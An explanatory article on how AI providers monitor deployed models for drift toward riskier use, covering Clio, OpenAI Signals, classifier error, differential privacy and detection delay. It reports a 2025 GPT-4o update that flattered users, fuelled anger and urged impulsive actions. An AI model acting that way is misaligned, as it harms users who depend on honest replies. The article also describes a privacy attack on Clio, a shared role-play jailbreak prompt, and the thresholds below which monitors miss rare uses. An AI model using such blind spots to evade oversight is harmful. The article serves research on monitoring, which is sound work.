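# Detecting When Use of a Deployed AI Model Shifts Toward Higher Risk

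## What does it mean for the use of a model to drift toward higher risk?

Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic let the public use their AI models over the internet. Such a company is a provider, and a model in public use is a deployed model. People use the same model to debug code, plan meals and talk through a divorce, and a few try to get help with something dangerous. The proportions of these uses change over the months as new users arrive and existing users find new things to do. A lasting change in these proportions is usage drift. It may well be harmless, but it is a drift toward higher risk when the uses that grow are those that lead to more harm.

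Tests before release cannot reveal such a shift, because it has not happened yet. This is one reason to monitor models after deployment. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) defines such monitoring broadly, as any measurement of a system that is at least partly in operation. The report, written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology after workshops with federal agencies and about 200 outside experts, lists detecting drift, setting baselines and working out what users intend among the unsolved problems.

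The unit of measurement is the conversation, one thread of messages between a user and the model. Staff cannot read millions of conversations, so a provider draws a sample and runs a usage classifier, often itself a language model, to label each one by topic, purpose or kind of risk. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) tracks what people discuss with ChatGPT from July 2024 to September 2026 in roughly this way, leaving out enterprise accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* uses a classifier with 53 categories and excludes banned users and anyone under 18. These exclusions are sensible in a study of adoption, but they would remove some of the most important people from a study of risk.

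Suppose a service carries 100 million conversations a day and samples 100,000 of them at random. Its classifier normally marks 0.10% of the sample as risky, or about 100 conversations a day. This percentage is the flagged rate. If the flagged rate rises to 0.15% and stays there, the classifier marks about 150 sampled conversations a day, and the whole service has about 50,000 more risky conversations every day. The starting rate of 0.10% is realistic. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) classified 1.5 million conversations from Anthropic's Claude.ai and found a severe potential to distort the user's picture of reality in 0.076% of them.

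The service may already have a filter that reads each conversation and blocks the ones that look dangerous, but it judges each conversation separately, so it doesn't detect a rise in the number of risky ones. If it catches 80% of the risky conversations, it might miss 20 a day in the sample before the rise and 30 a day after, even though it still catches the same share. The provider can count the filter's decisions and divide by the traffic, but it is then measuring a population and faces all the difficulties of doing so.

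Some risks hardly exist at the level of one conversation. Rao and colleagues relay a concern about harm that is spread over thousands of people and "potentially unobservable at the individual level". It is ordinary for one person to ask a model to word a difficult message to a partner. If a large share of users stopped writing such messages themselves, that would be a change across the population, and a filter could still approve every conversation involved. One workshop participant pointed out that the stakes also depend on who is using a system, such as children or doctors. Two conversations may therefore carry different risks even when their text is much the same.

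### Four changes behind one number

Suppose the number on the hypothetical service's dashboard rises from 100 to 150. Users may have changed what they do, but there are other possible causes.

Input drift is any change in the distribution of the text or files that people send, whether or not the purpose or the risk changes. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, found that the average prompt grew from about 1,500 tokens (word fragments) to over 6,000. Programming drove most of the growth. Requests about code routinely exceeded 20,000 tokens, while prompts in other categories stayed short. A developer who pastes in a whole codebase instead of a single function does not appear to be doing anything riskier. Yet a monitor that compared this year's text with last year's would find a large difference, and a classifier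 that handles long inputs badly could flag more requests as prompts grew longer.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) argues that an alarm should ignore benign shifts and respond only to harmful ones. In its example of medical diagnosis, more patients have the disease in flu season and mutations may also alter the symptoms, so the data can change in several ways at once. These changes call for intervention only if the diagnostic model's errors increase.

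Usage drift is a change in what people do with a model. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which the company had not seen as much of even a year earlier. OpenAI gave no figures, so the size of the change is unknown, but the company concluded that it had to treat this use with much more care.

Usage drift normally brings some input drift, since people who want different things write different words, but the input drift can be faint. *DriftGuard* (Xin, Cai and colleagues, 2026) compared earlier and later comments from Civil Comments, an archive of online discussion. Its measure of overall text difference, based on short runs of characters, was 0.0775, far below the alarm threshold of 0.30. Yet the share of comments attacking people's identity rose by 3.25 percentage points. The share that the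 study's classifier predicted to be toxic barely moved, while the share that were toxic but missed rose by 1.23 points. These are comments between people rather than prompts to a model, and the study capped the number of toxic and harmless comments drawn from each year, which probably held the overall toxic share steady. The more reliable finding is that identity attacks rose while the text measure showed little change, which means that the lack of an alarm from a text monitor is poor evidence that risk hasn't changed.

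A model's behaviour can change while its users' behaviour stays the same. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI says the updated model validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company's tests before launch and a trial with a small number of users had both looked good. It began to roll the update back on 28 April. The public's reasons for using ChatGPT are unlikely to have changed much over those few days, but a usage classifier that reads both sides of a conversation would have had more to flag, because the replies were worse.

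The last candidate is measurement drift, in which the measured rate changes because the classifier, the sampling or the enforcement effort has changed. If engineers at the invented service switched to a classifier that was better at spotting risky conversations, the flagged rate could rise from 0.10% to 0.15% overnight with the same users and the same model.

This effect can be large in official counts. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) collects reports of suspected child sexual exploitation in the United States. According to *The Work Never Stops* (2026), NCMEC received more than 1.5 million reports in 2025 with some link to generative AI. Amazon AI Services sent 1.1 million of them, and those contained no actionable information. In the same data, online platforms' reports of child sex trafficking rose from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025. NCMEC attributes that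 rise directly to a new law, the REPORT Act, which expanded what platforms must report, and it regards the higher number as closer to the truth. Measurement drift can therefore make a count more accurate, but comparing the two years still can't show whether trafficking itself increased.

### The mix of uses and the rate within each

Suppose the provider has ruled out the classifier and the model, and the users really have changed. There are still two ways for the overall rate to rise. Let $s_k$ be the share of conversations that belong to kind of use $k$, and $r_k$ the fraction of conversations of that kind that are risky. The overall rate is

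$$R = \sum_k s_k r_k$$

Suppose there are only two kinds of use. Personal advice makes up 10% of traffic and has a risk rate of 1%, while coding makes up the other 90% and has a risk rate of 0.01%. The overall rate is 0.10 × 1% + 0.90 × 0.01% = 0.109%. If personal advice grows to 15% of traffic and the risk rate of each kind stays the same, the overall rate becomes 0.15 × 1% + 0.85 × 0.01% = 0.1585%. This shift of five percentage points in the mix raises the overall rate by 45%, which is nearly all of the rise at the invented service.

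Other changes lead to exactly the same total:

| What changed | Personal advice (share, risk rate) | Coding (share, risk rate) | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10%, 1% | 90%, 0.01% | 0.109% |
| More people seek personal advice | 15%, 1% | 85%, 0.01% | 0.1585% |
| Personal advice becomes riskier | 10%, 1.495% | 90%, 0.01% | 0.1585% |
| Coding becomes riskier | 10%, 1% | 90%, 0.065% | 0.1585% |

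The bottom row is the alarming one. Coding has become six and a half times as risky, perhaps because a group of users has found a way to do damage with it, but the overall figure is the same as if questions about relationships had become more popular.

Writing the new values with a prime, the change splits into two sums:

$$R' - R = \sum_k (s'_k - s_k)\, r_k + \sum_k s'_k\,(r'_k - r_k)$$

The first sum is the effect of the change in mix, and the second is the effect of the change in rates within each kind. (It is equally correct to use the new rates in the first sum and the old shares in the second, though this gives slightly different numbers when both shares and rates change.) One effect can raise the overall rate while the other lowers it. Suppose the provider makes the model safer, so that both risk rates fall by a tenth, to 0.9% and 0.009%, while personal advice grows to 15% as before.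 The overall rate still rises, from 0.109% to about 0.143%, so anyone who looked only at that rate would wrongly conclude that the safety work had failed.

Risk differs enough between kinds of use for a change in the mix to matter. Sharma and colleagues looked for conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user by distorting their beliefs, value judgments or actions. They found this potential in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, and in under 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. They also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The six riskiest subject areas all grew as a share of these conversations, but the rates within those areas rose too, so the change in mix could not explain the whole increase in risk.

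Users did not necessarily behave more riskily within each subject. The mix of people who leave ratings may have changed. As models improve, fewer people may complain about failed tasks, which would make personal conversations a larger share of the rated ones. New Claude models also came out during the period. The researchers do not claim to know which of these mattered most, and the data do not seem sufficient to determine this.

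Whether a shift appears as a change in the mix of uses or as a higher rate of risk within one use depends on how finely the classifier divides them. For example, "relationships" covers both gift ideas and threats from a former partner. If conversations about threats replace some of those about gifts, a classifier with a single "relationships" category records a higher rate of risk within that category, while one that separates the two topics records a change in the mix. Both results are correct, but a provider has to keep the categories fixed to compare one month with another.

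### Baselines, false alarms and delay

A rise in a rate is measured against a baseline, which is the rate, or range of rates, that counts as "no change". At the invented service the baseline is 0.10%, or an average of 100 conversations a day, but the daily count varies by chance even when the underlying rate stays the same. If the conversations are independent of one another, the count will fall between about 80 and 120 on nineteen days out of twenty.

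A change that isn't due to chance may still be small enough to tolerate. Podkopaev and Ramdas's test gives a warning only once the evidence shows that risk exceeds its original level by more than an amount the user chose in advance. They define risk as a model's average loss, such as its share of wrong answers, but the idea also applies to flagged conversations if each one counts as 1 and every other conversation as 0. Xin and colleagues likewise describe their alarm thresholds as settings of risk tolerance. No statistical method can choose the tolerance, so a person has to decide whether 0.11% is high enough to act on.

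The baseline also has to come from traffic similar to the traffic being monitored. Leong (2026), in *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, tested a monitor that compares a safety classifier's recent scores with a fixed reference set. On the mixed traffic of a deployed service, the monitor's false alarm rate was 5.4 times as high unless Leong recalibrated the monitor on representative traffic.

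A false alarm is an alarm that goes off when the monitored rate has not changed. Detection delay is the time, or the number of conversations, between a real change and the alarm. Reducing one tends to increase the other, because a single high count looks the same whether luck or a real change produced it, and the usual way to tell them apart is to demand more evidence, which takes longer to arrive. Suppose the invented service sounds the alarm on any day with more than 120 flagged conversations. With nothing wrong, chance will set it off about once every six weeks. Moving the line to 130 cuts that to about once in nineteen months. Against a sudden jump to 150 a day the stricter line costs almost nothing, since either one will nearly always catch it on the first day. Against a smaller rise, to 120 a day, the average wait grows from about two days to about six. (The formal guarantees that statisticians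 attach to alarms are refinements of this trade.)

The size of the rise also matters in more elaborate schemes. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that, for one such method, the expected delay varies inversely with the gap between the old risk and the new. Delays can be long, as in an experiment in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026). At step 200, the researchers began feeding a question-answering model prompts that were too hard for it, and its true risk passed the permitted limit at step 280. The newer of two monitoring methods raised the alarm at around step 500, and the other at around step 530. A reported delay is hard to interpret without its starting point, because these delays were roughly 220 and 250 steps from when the risk passed the limit, but 300 and 330 from the first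 hard prompts.

More data lets the provider have both fewer false alarms and shorter delays. If the invented service sampled 400,000 conversations a day, chance variation would be half as large relative to the rate. The provider would also start to detect real changes too small to matter, which is why it needs the tolerance.

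## How do providers learn what their models are used for?

The invented service already has a classifier that marks conversations as risky, but it is hard to decide well what the classifier should look for without knowing how people use the model. The provider also has to learn this without letting its staff browse private conversations. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published their methods. Anthropic's Clio groups similar conversations and then describes the groups, while OpenAI's Signals sorts messages into categories that researchers chose beforehand.

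### Clio: grouping first, naming afterwards

*Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a series of steps in which language models read user conversations. A small model first answers fixed questions about each conversation, such as what the user asked for and in what language. The most important answer is a short summary of the request, which the model is instructed to write without names or other private details.

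Another program converts each summary into an embedding, a long list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. An algorithm called k-means then sorts the embeddings into $k$ groups, or clusters. It looks for the centre points $c_1, \dots, c_k$ that make

$$\sum_i \min_j \lVert e_i - c_j \rVert^2$$

as small as possible, where $e_i$ is the embedding of conversation $i$. Each conversation joins the cluster with the nearest centre. For a large sample $k$ can run to many thousands.

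A larger model reads some of the summaries in each cluster, writes a title and description for the cluster, and then arranges the clusters into a hierarchy. In one example from public data, someone wanted a caption for a video about marketing. The conversation went into a cluster of requests for social media captions, which was part of a wider group on social media content, itself part of a group on digital marketing. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that a run on 100,000 conversations, the invented service's daily sample, would cost about $49.

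Clio protects privacy in four steps. The model that summarizes conversations is instructed to leave out private details, the system drops clusters with too few accounts or conversations, the model that describes clusters is also instructed to omit private details, and a final model removes any description that still contains identifying information. In a test on 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the cluster descriptions, which are what analysts see.

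Staff also checked Clio's summaries of 200 conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged by safety tools, and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some requests and tended to keep the more harmful ones. The researchers then generated 19,476 artificial conversations on 20 known topics, and Clio put 94% of them under the right topic. On a similar set about worrying subjects, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to worse test data, because Claude tended to avoid writing such conversations, and partly to overlap between the categories.

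These results are good for broad topics, but they don't show how well Clio would find a risky use that made up one conversation in a thousand. Accuracy was also lower on the material that matters most for risk. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that the 2024 team tested the system, now called Anthropic Insights, with questions about the topic of a conversation. Nobody validated questions that ask for a judgment of the model's behaviour or the user's emotional state.

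### What Anthropic's safety staff do with it

For safety work, Anthropic turns off the system's minimum cluster sizes and final privacy check, and a small number of authorised staff can trace results back to individual accounts.

Clio can help find coordinated abuse. It found a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, so a filter that checked them one at a time would have passed them all. Investigators concluded that the accounts were working together and removed them. In another cluster, many accounts used the same elaborate prompt to get Claude to engage in sexual role-play. Clio also led staff to several accounts that were reselling access to Claude.

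Staff also check usage at times when they expect surprises. In October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that could operate a computer, and ran Clio on a large sample of conversations that used this ability. Before that year's US elections, a model selected conversations about politics and voting, and Clio clustered them. Most of the election activity that Anthropic later removed was ordinary campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which its rules forbid. A topic too rare to form clusters in the whole traffic can form them in a sample selected for that topic, but staff must know in advance which topic to select.

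Clio's third use is checking existing classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a model score 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were. They compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that Anthropic's safety classifiers had flagged, and found a correlation of 0.71. The disagreements included job applications, harmless programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons monsters, all of which the classifiers had wrongly flagged, and translations of sexually explicit text, which they had often missed. In one cluster of unrestrained role-play on sensitive themes, the classifiers flagged only 31% of conversations. The scores also come from a model, so they can't establish whether the classifiers were right about any given conversation, but the model's ranking agreed well with that of staff on the 200 conversations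 they read.

The monster example shows that a flagged rate can rise with no change in risk, as it would if the game became more popular. Someone monitoring the rate would find the reason faster by reading a description of the clusters behind the rise than by looking at the rate alone.

Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio finds patterns across many conversations, but is no use for a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Anthropic doesn't automatically ban accounts because of a cluster, and treats the output as a lead for people to follow up.

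### Signals: the same labels every month

OpenAI built Signals for another purpose, which it described as providing public data on how people are adopting AI to help workers, educators and policymakers (OpenAI, 2026). The current edition is *OpenAI Signals v3.0*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2026). OpenAI published detailed steps and settings with version 1.0 in February 2026 and may have changed some of them since.

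In that version, OpenAI drew 100,000 ChatGPT messages from each month. An internal language model removed personal details from the text, and the pipeline cut the link between message and account. Then gpt-5-mini labelled each message, with up to ten earlier messages as context and each message cut to its first 5,000 characters. OpenAI's *Download data and methodology* explains that the limit reduces the variability from very long inputs. The limit also means that the classifier receives only a tenth of a 50,000-character file pasted into a message.

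The labels cover whether a message is related to work; whether the user is asking for information, having something done, or expressing a feeling or opinion; which of 24 topics the message concerns; and which kind of work activity it concerns. None of them concerns risk. OpenAI publishes the 24 topics as seven broad ones, so "relationships and personal reflection", for example, is grouped with greetings and games under "self-expression". The published series can therefore show some changes in the mix of uses, but a rise in personal advice would be hard to tell from a rise in small talk.

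OpenAI tested its classifiers on WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations that users of a third-party chatbot agreed to share. People can read these without invading anyone's privacy, so OpenAI could compare the model's labels with human ones. However, that chatbot's users may not resemble ChatGPT's. In an Anthropic pilot in spring 2026, groups from Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each studied about 250,000 Claude conversations through Clio, after first trying their questions on WildChat. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), some questions that had worked well on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude conversations, because WildChat contains more casual and creative use.

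Some evidence also supports using WildChat. Researchers at OpenAI measured how often various models misbehaved on WildChat prompts, and the rates predicted those in ChatGPT's real traffic surprisingly well. This is encouraging for estimates of how often a model misbehaves, but it is weaker evidence about whether a classifier puts users' requests in the right category, which was the problem in the pilot.

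Google and Microsoft have published comparable studies. *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0* (Iscenko, Strand and colleagues, 2026) uses 15 million interactions with Gemini and Google's AI search. Axios (2026) reports in *Google: AI adoption at work is broad, but automation remains limited* that the data came from two weeks in April, and that automated systems matched work-related requests to 4,000 occupational tasks and the rest to the categories of a US government survey of how people spend their time. *It's About Time* (Costa-Gomes, Chen and colleagues, 2025) covers 37.5 million conversations with Microsoft's Copilot assistant from January to September 2025. In announcing the study, Costa-Gomes and Spielman (2025) say that the system extracts only a summary of each conversation and works out the topic from that. ATLAS measures economic activity and the Copilot study measures when and on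 which devices people seek help, so neither monitors risk.

### Fixed labels or clusters?

Fixed labels make it possible to compare figures from month to month. If 4% of messages were about cooking in March and 5% in April, people probably sent a larger share of messages about cooking. But the comparison works only if the rest of the method also stays the same. For Signals, OpenAI reused the label definitions from an earlier paper, *How People Use ChatGPT*, but changed the sampling. *How People Use ChatGPT* picked conversations at random and then one message from each, whereas Signals picks messages at random, so long conversations count for more. OpenAI notes that some of the reported shares differ as a result, which is a small case of measurement drift. Clio's developers have used both kinds of sampling, for different analyses.

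A classifier with fixed labels can't identify a use its designers didn't think of. When people begin to use a model for something new, their messages go into "other" or the nearest existing category. OpenAI's list of work activities has an "other" group, which also includes rare activities, partly for privacy. Growth in an "other" category is a hint that something has changed, but it doesn't show what the change is.

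Clusters can reveal the new use because nobody has to name it beforehand, but Anthropic states that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. The model may word its summaries differently, and k-means divides a continuous spread of conversations, so the boundaries can reasonably fall in many places. Suppose that 300 of the invented service's sampled conversations concern tax avoidance. They might form one cluster on Monday and two clusters, of 180 and 120, on Tuesday. An alarm set on Monday's cluster would then show a 40% drop, from 300 to 180, even though the use hadn't changed.

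The descriptions are also biased, because Clio's prompts slightly favour clusters that clearly describe harmful behaviour. This helps staff find problems but makes ordinary conversations look worse. Anthropic's example is legal guidance described as "uncredentialed legal advice". If a question requires a criticism of every conversation, the model will give one every time, however trivial. Anthropic therefore tells researchers to let the model give an answer such as "nothing notable", and not to treat cluster sizes as measurements of how common a harm is. To measure prevalence, it recommends sorting conversations into fixed categories, then using clusters to see what each category contains.

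It seems best for a provider that wants to detect drift to repeat three steps: cluster conversations to find an unfamiliar use, have a person write a definition of it, and run a classifier that counts it every day. If the provider also runs the new classifier on stored conversations from earlier months, it gets a baseline immediately, though only as far back as it has kept the conversations.

In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses …*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) at Google used clustering to suggest categories for how people make images with Gemini, then sorted conversations into five of them. They discarded conversations that were unclear or fitted none of the categories. This made the comparisons cleaner, but anyone monitoring for new uses would want to look most closely at the discarded conversations.

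### Who is missing from the sample

Like OpenAI's study of adoption, the February 2026 version of Signals leaves out banned users and people who say they are under 18. It also excludes deactivated accounts, deleted conversations and people who have opted out of having their messages used for training. Enterprise customers are missing too, which OpenAI warns probably makes business use look smaller than it is. These gaps are a bigger problem for anyone studying misuse, because people who misuse a model have an obvious reason to delete their conversations.

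Leaving out banned accounts makes the rate too low, and also makes it depend on how much enforcement the provider does. Suppose risky conversations at the invented service rise from 100 to 150 a day in the sample, and the provider responds by banning the accounts behind 60 of them. A sample drawn afterwards contains only 90, so the chart shows a fall from 100 to 90.

Excluding banned accounts can also create a false trend. Suppose risky conversations hold steady at 100 a day, and the provider bans a fifth of the accounts responsible within a month and three-fifths within a year. If it now draws a fresh sample for every past month, it will count about 80 risky conversations a day for last month and about 40 for the same month a year earlier. Risk appears to have doubled, but only because the provider has had less time to find the recent offenders. The provider can avoid this by sampling and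 labeling each day's conversations promptly and keeping the counts, whatever happens to the accounts later.

Other samples also leave out some users. The public results from Clio cover only individual users of Claude.ai, not business customers or people who use Claude through its programming interface, although the safety team also runs Clio on some programming interface traffic. GeekWire (2025) reported that Microsoft's Copilot study excluded enterprise and school accounts. *AI in the Enterprise* (2026), a Microsoft study of the workplace version, analysed 105,000 conversations from one week in February but excluded educational institutions and data subject to the company's EU storage rules. Because both Microsoft studies exclude schools, students moving between personal and school accounts could change the measured mix of uses in a way that looks like a change in behaviour.

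### Differential privacy

Removing names doesn't guarantee privacy, since an unusual combination of details can still identify someone. Differential privacy is a stricter standard. It requires the provider to add randomness to what it publishes, so that the results would look almost the same with or without any single record. Let $x$ and $x'$ be two datasets that differ by one record, and let $\mathcal{M}$ be the randomised procedure that produces the published results. As Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, set out the standard definition, $\mathcal{M}$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set of possible results $E$,

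$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(x) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[\mathcal{M}(x') \in E] + \delta.$$

A smaller $\varepsilon$ gives stronger privacy. Tucker-Ray and colleagues achieved $\varepsilon = 0.04$ and $\delta = 0$ in their study of 2.1 million Gemini conversations, so one conversation can change the probability of any result by at most about 4%. Signals uses $\varepsilon = 2$ and a very small $\delta$, so one message can change the probability by up to a factor of about seven, plus $\delta$. Because this guarantee applies to a single message, it is weaker for a person who has sent thousands.

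The usual way to protect a count is to add random noise to it, often from a Laplace distribution, a symmetrical curve with a sharp peak at zero. Its standard deviation here is $\sqrt{2}/\varepsilon$. Suppose the invented service added this noise to its published daily flagged count. With $\varepsilon = 2$, the noise would have a standard deviation of 0.7 conversations, which is negligible next to the count's own chance variation of about 10. With $\varepsilon = 0.04$, it would be about 35, and on one day in twenty the noise alone would move the count by 75 or more. Nobody could then reliably tell a day with 150 flagged conversations from a day with 100. The average over a week would probably still show the rise, so this level of privacy would delay detection by several days.

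The price goes up with every overlapping table the provider publishes from the same data. If it divided $\varepsilon = 2$ equally among 24 tables, each table would get about 0.083 and the noise in each count would have a standard deviation of 17. Signals does in fact have 24 sets of figures, and OpenAI uses a more economical calculation with Gaussian noise (the familiar bell curve). One message can affect at most 21 of the sets, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, so its greatest total influence is

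$$\Delta = \sqrt{21 \times 1.5^2} \approx 6.87,$$

and the noise has to be large enough to hide a change of that size.

Sampling reduces the noise required, because an outsider can't be sure that a particular message was in the sample at all. If a fraction $s$ of messages goes into the sample, OpenAI can calibrate the noise to the looser value

$$\varepsilon' = \ln\left(1 + \frac{e^{\varepsilon} - 1}{s}\right).$$

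Sampling one message in a thousand turns $\varepsilon = 2$ into $\varepsilon' \approx 8.8$. Google's study also sampled at random, so it added less noise than $\varepsilon = 0.04$ would otherwise require. Even so, Tucker-Ray and colleagues say that noise prevented precise comparisons of the length and wording of conversations in different categories.

For a given level of privacy, the noise is the same size whether a category is large or small. An error of 17 messages hardly matters in a category of 10,000, but it can hide a category of 10, so it can hide a new use while it is still small.

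### How small new uses stay hidden

Counts are fairly easy to protect with noise, but written descriptions are harder. Tamkin and colleagues judged that they could not readily apply a formal privacy guarantee to Clio's text, so they relied on several layers of filtering. Liu and colleagues at Google built Urania to provide such a guarantee. It adds noise when it chooses the cluster centres and again when it counts the conversations in each cluster, and it skips clusters whose noisy count falls below a threshold. For each sampled conversation, a language model then picks up to five keywords from a list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals and passes only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the final description. Because that model never receives the conversations, it cannot leak private details from them.

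The same design makes it hard for Urania to describe something new, because the description can't contain a word that isn't on the list. The list can come from the conversations themselves, but a word has to appear in enough of them to pass another private selection step. Noise can also lift an empty cluster over the threshold. Urania then assigns it random keywords, and the output may describe a use that nobody made of the model. Combinations of attributes are another weak point. *SHIP* (2026), which presents a newer private method, observes that existing work mostly releases each attribute separately. Separate totals could show more chemistry questions and more Portuguese messages without showing whether these were the same conversations.

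Providers might instead accept Clio's less formal protections if those were secure. Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested these protections in *CLIOPATRA*, using their own copy of Clio and mixing conversations from invented patients with WildChat conversations. They assumed an attacker who could plant conversations in the data and already knew a few facts about the targeted patient. In the most vulnerable configuration, the attack revealed the patient's medical history in 65% of cases, and when it gave an answer it was almost always right. With Claude models and a better-informed attacker, increasing the sample from 1,000 to 100,000 conversations reduced the share of medical histories revealed from 26% to 2%.

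Anthropic accepts that such an attack is possible but considers it extremely difficult in practice. An attacker would have to plant conversations without knowing the study's question or dates, and those conversations would have to survive random sampling and human review. In an audit of the pilot, a team at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the released data, and failed. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit didn't cover an attacker who could plant conversations, and that people close to an outside study might know its details. The attack has never been shown against Anthropic's live system, but the audit doesn't rule it out.

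The Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic didn't count this as a breach of privacy, but it plans to substantially raise the minimum number of users per cluster. Minimums are an effective protection, and Anthropic says they exist to keep low-frequency topics from exposing individuals. But they also hide some of the topics that would be most useful for detecting drift.

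Suppose the invented service runs a system like Clio on each day's 100,000 sampled conversations and drops clusters with fewer than 50, the minimum that Tucker-Ray and colleagues used. To appear as a cluster, a use must make up at least 0.05% of traffic, or about 50,000 conversations a day across the whole service. The rise from 100 to 150 flagged conversations could just form a cluster if all 50 extra ones were of the same new kind. If they were of five kinds, with ten each, none would appear. A new use that began with five sampled conversations a day and doubled every month would take a little over three months to pass the minimum of 50. Raising the minimum to 200 would add two months.

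Until then, the conversations may still appear under a description written mainly for something else, because K-means may place them in a neighbouring cluster, or Anthropic may merge their cluster with another if it is too small to release. Anthropic's own safety team can avoid much of this delay because it runs Clio without the minimums. Outside researchers can't, and they are also limited because each study in the pilot drew its own sample from a single period. Anthropic says it would have to reconsider its privacy analysis before supporting research that follows use over time.

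## How accurate is a measured rate of risky use?

A usage classifier misses some risky conversations and flags some harmless ones, so the flagged rate is not the rate of risky use. The classifier's sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of risky conversations that it flags. Its false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that it flags. Its precision is the share of flagged conversations that are risky.

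Suppose the invented service's classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.055%, and that 0.05% of conversations really are risky. The daily sample of 100,000 then contains 50 risky conversations, and the classifier flags 45 of them, along with 55 of the 99,950 harmless ones. That makes 100 flags, the usual 0.10%, and more than half are wrong. The classifier classifies 99.94% of conversations correctly, but harmless conversations outnumber risky ones by about 2,000 to one, so even a tiny error rate among them produces more false flags than correct ones.

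When the flagged rate rises to 0.15%, there are at least two possible explanations:

| | True rate | False positive rate | Correct flags | False flags | Flagged rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.05% | 0.055% | 45 | 55 | 0.10% | 45% |
| Risky use grows | 0.106% | 0.055% | 95 | 55 | 0.15% | 63% |
| The classifier changes | 0.05% | 0.105% | 45 | 105 | 0.15% | 30% |

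If the flagged rate rose because risky use grew, then risky use has more than doubled, even though the flagged rate has gone up by only half, because the number of false flags has stayed at 55. If it rose because the classifier changed, users are behaving as before, and the classifier is wrongly flagging one more in every 2,000 harmless conversations. A test on a few thousand conversations could easily miss an increase that small.

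A change in sensitivity couldn't have the same effect, because even a classifier that found every risky conversation would add only five flags a day. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* that false positives dominate the error when violations are rare. Their system at Pinterest estimates daily what share of views go to content that breaks the site's rules. Because labelling errors mostly push these estimates upwards, they treat an unexpected rise as suspect until someone has checked it.

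Precision depends on how common risky conversations are, as well as on the classifier. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) studied real conversations with Ash, a mental-health chatbot made by Slingshot AI, which employs several of the researchers. Clinicians read 600 randomly chosen conversations and found suicidal thoughts or self-injury in six. A language model had flagged all six, along with five others, so its precision was 55%. Its false positive rate was 5 in 594, or 0.84%. At the invented service, where risky conversations are a twentieth as common, the same error rate would produce about 840 false flags a day and a precision below 6%. The model's measured sensitivity was 100%, but with only six cases the 95% confidence interval runs from 54% to 100%.

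### OpenAI's estimates of distress among its users

The best-known published rates of this kind come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). OpenAI estimated that 0.15% of weekly ChatGPT users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some overlap between the groups. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* used ChatGPT's more than 800 million weekly users to convert the first two rates to about 1.2 million and 560,000 people.

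OpenAI warns that these conversations are so rare that small differences in method can change the figures significantly. It also says it has to accept some false positives to find a useful share of the real cases. The post gives neither a sensitivity nor a false positive rate, so a reader can't tell how large the error is. If the method wrongly counted 0.035% of the people without signs of psychosis or mania, half of the 0.07% would be false positives.

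Counting people rather than messages makes false positives more likely, because each message a person sends is another chance to count them wrongly. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and a single flag is enough to count the person who sent it. In a week, it will wrongly count about 0.05% of people who send 50 messages and 0.10% of people who send 100. The rate per user could therefore rise just because people were using the product more. OpenAI also reports rates per message, which don't have this problem. These are 0.05% for suicidal thoughts or intent and 0.01% for psychosis or mania. But the message figure for suicide includes implicit signs, while the user figure covers only explicit ones, so one can't be calculated from the other.

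The post also reports that clinicians agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time when judging whether the model's replies were desirable. They were not judging whether a user was suicidal, so this agreement rate doesn't measure the error in the 0.15% figure.

Steven Adler, who led product safety at OpenAI in 2021 and left the company in late 2024, criticised the figures in a *New York Times* essay the next day. Tangermann's *Former OpenAI Insider Says It’s Failed Its Users* quotes him as calling them a "great first step" but objecting that they came "without comparison to rates from the past few months". According to DT Next's *Moral hazard*, a reworded version of the essay, Adler wanted regular reports, perhaps every quarter. Raicu's *About Chatbot Psychosis* recalls his earlier argument that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

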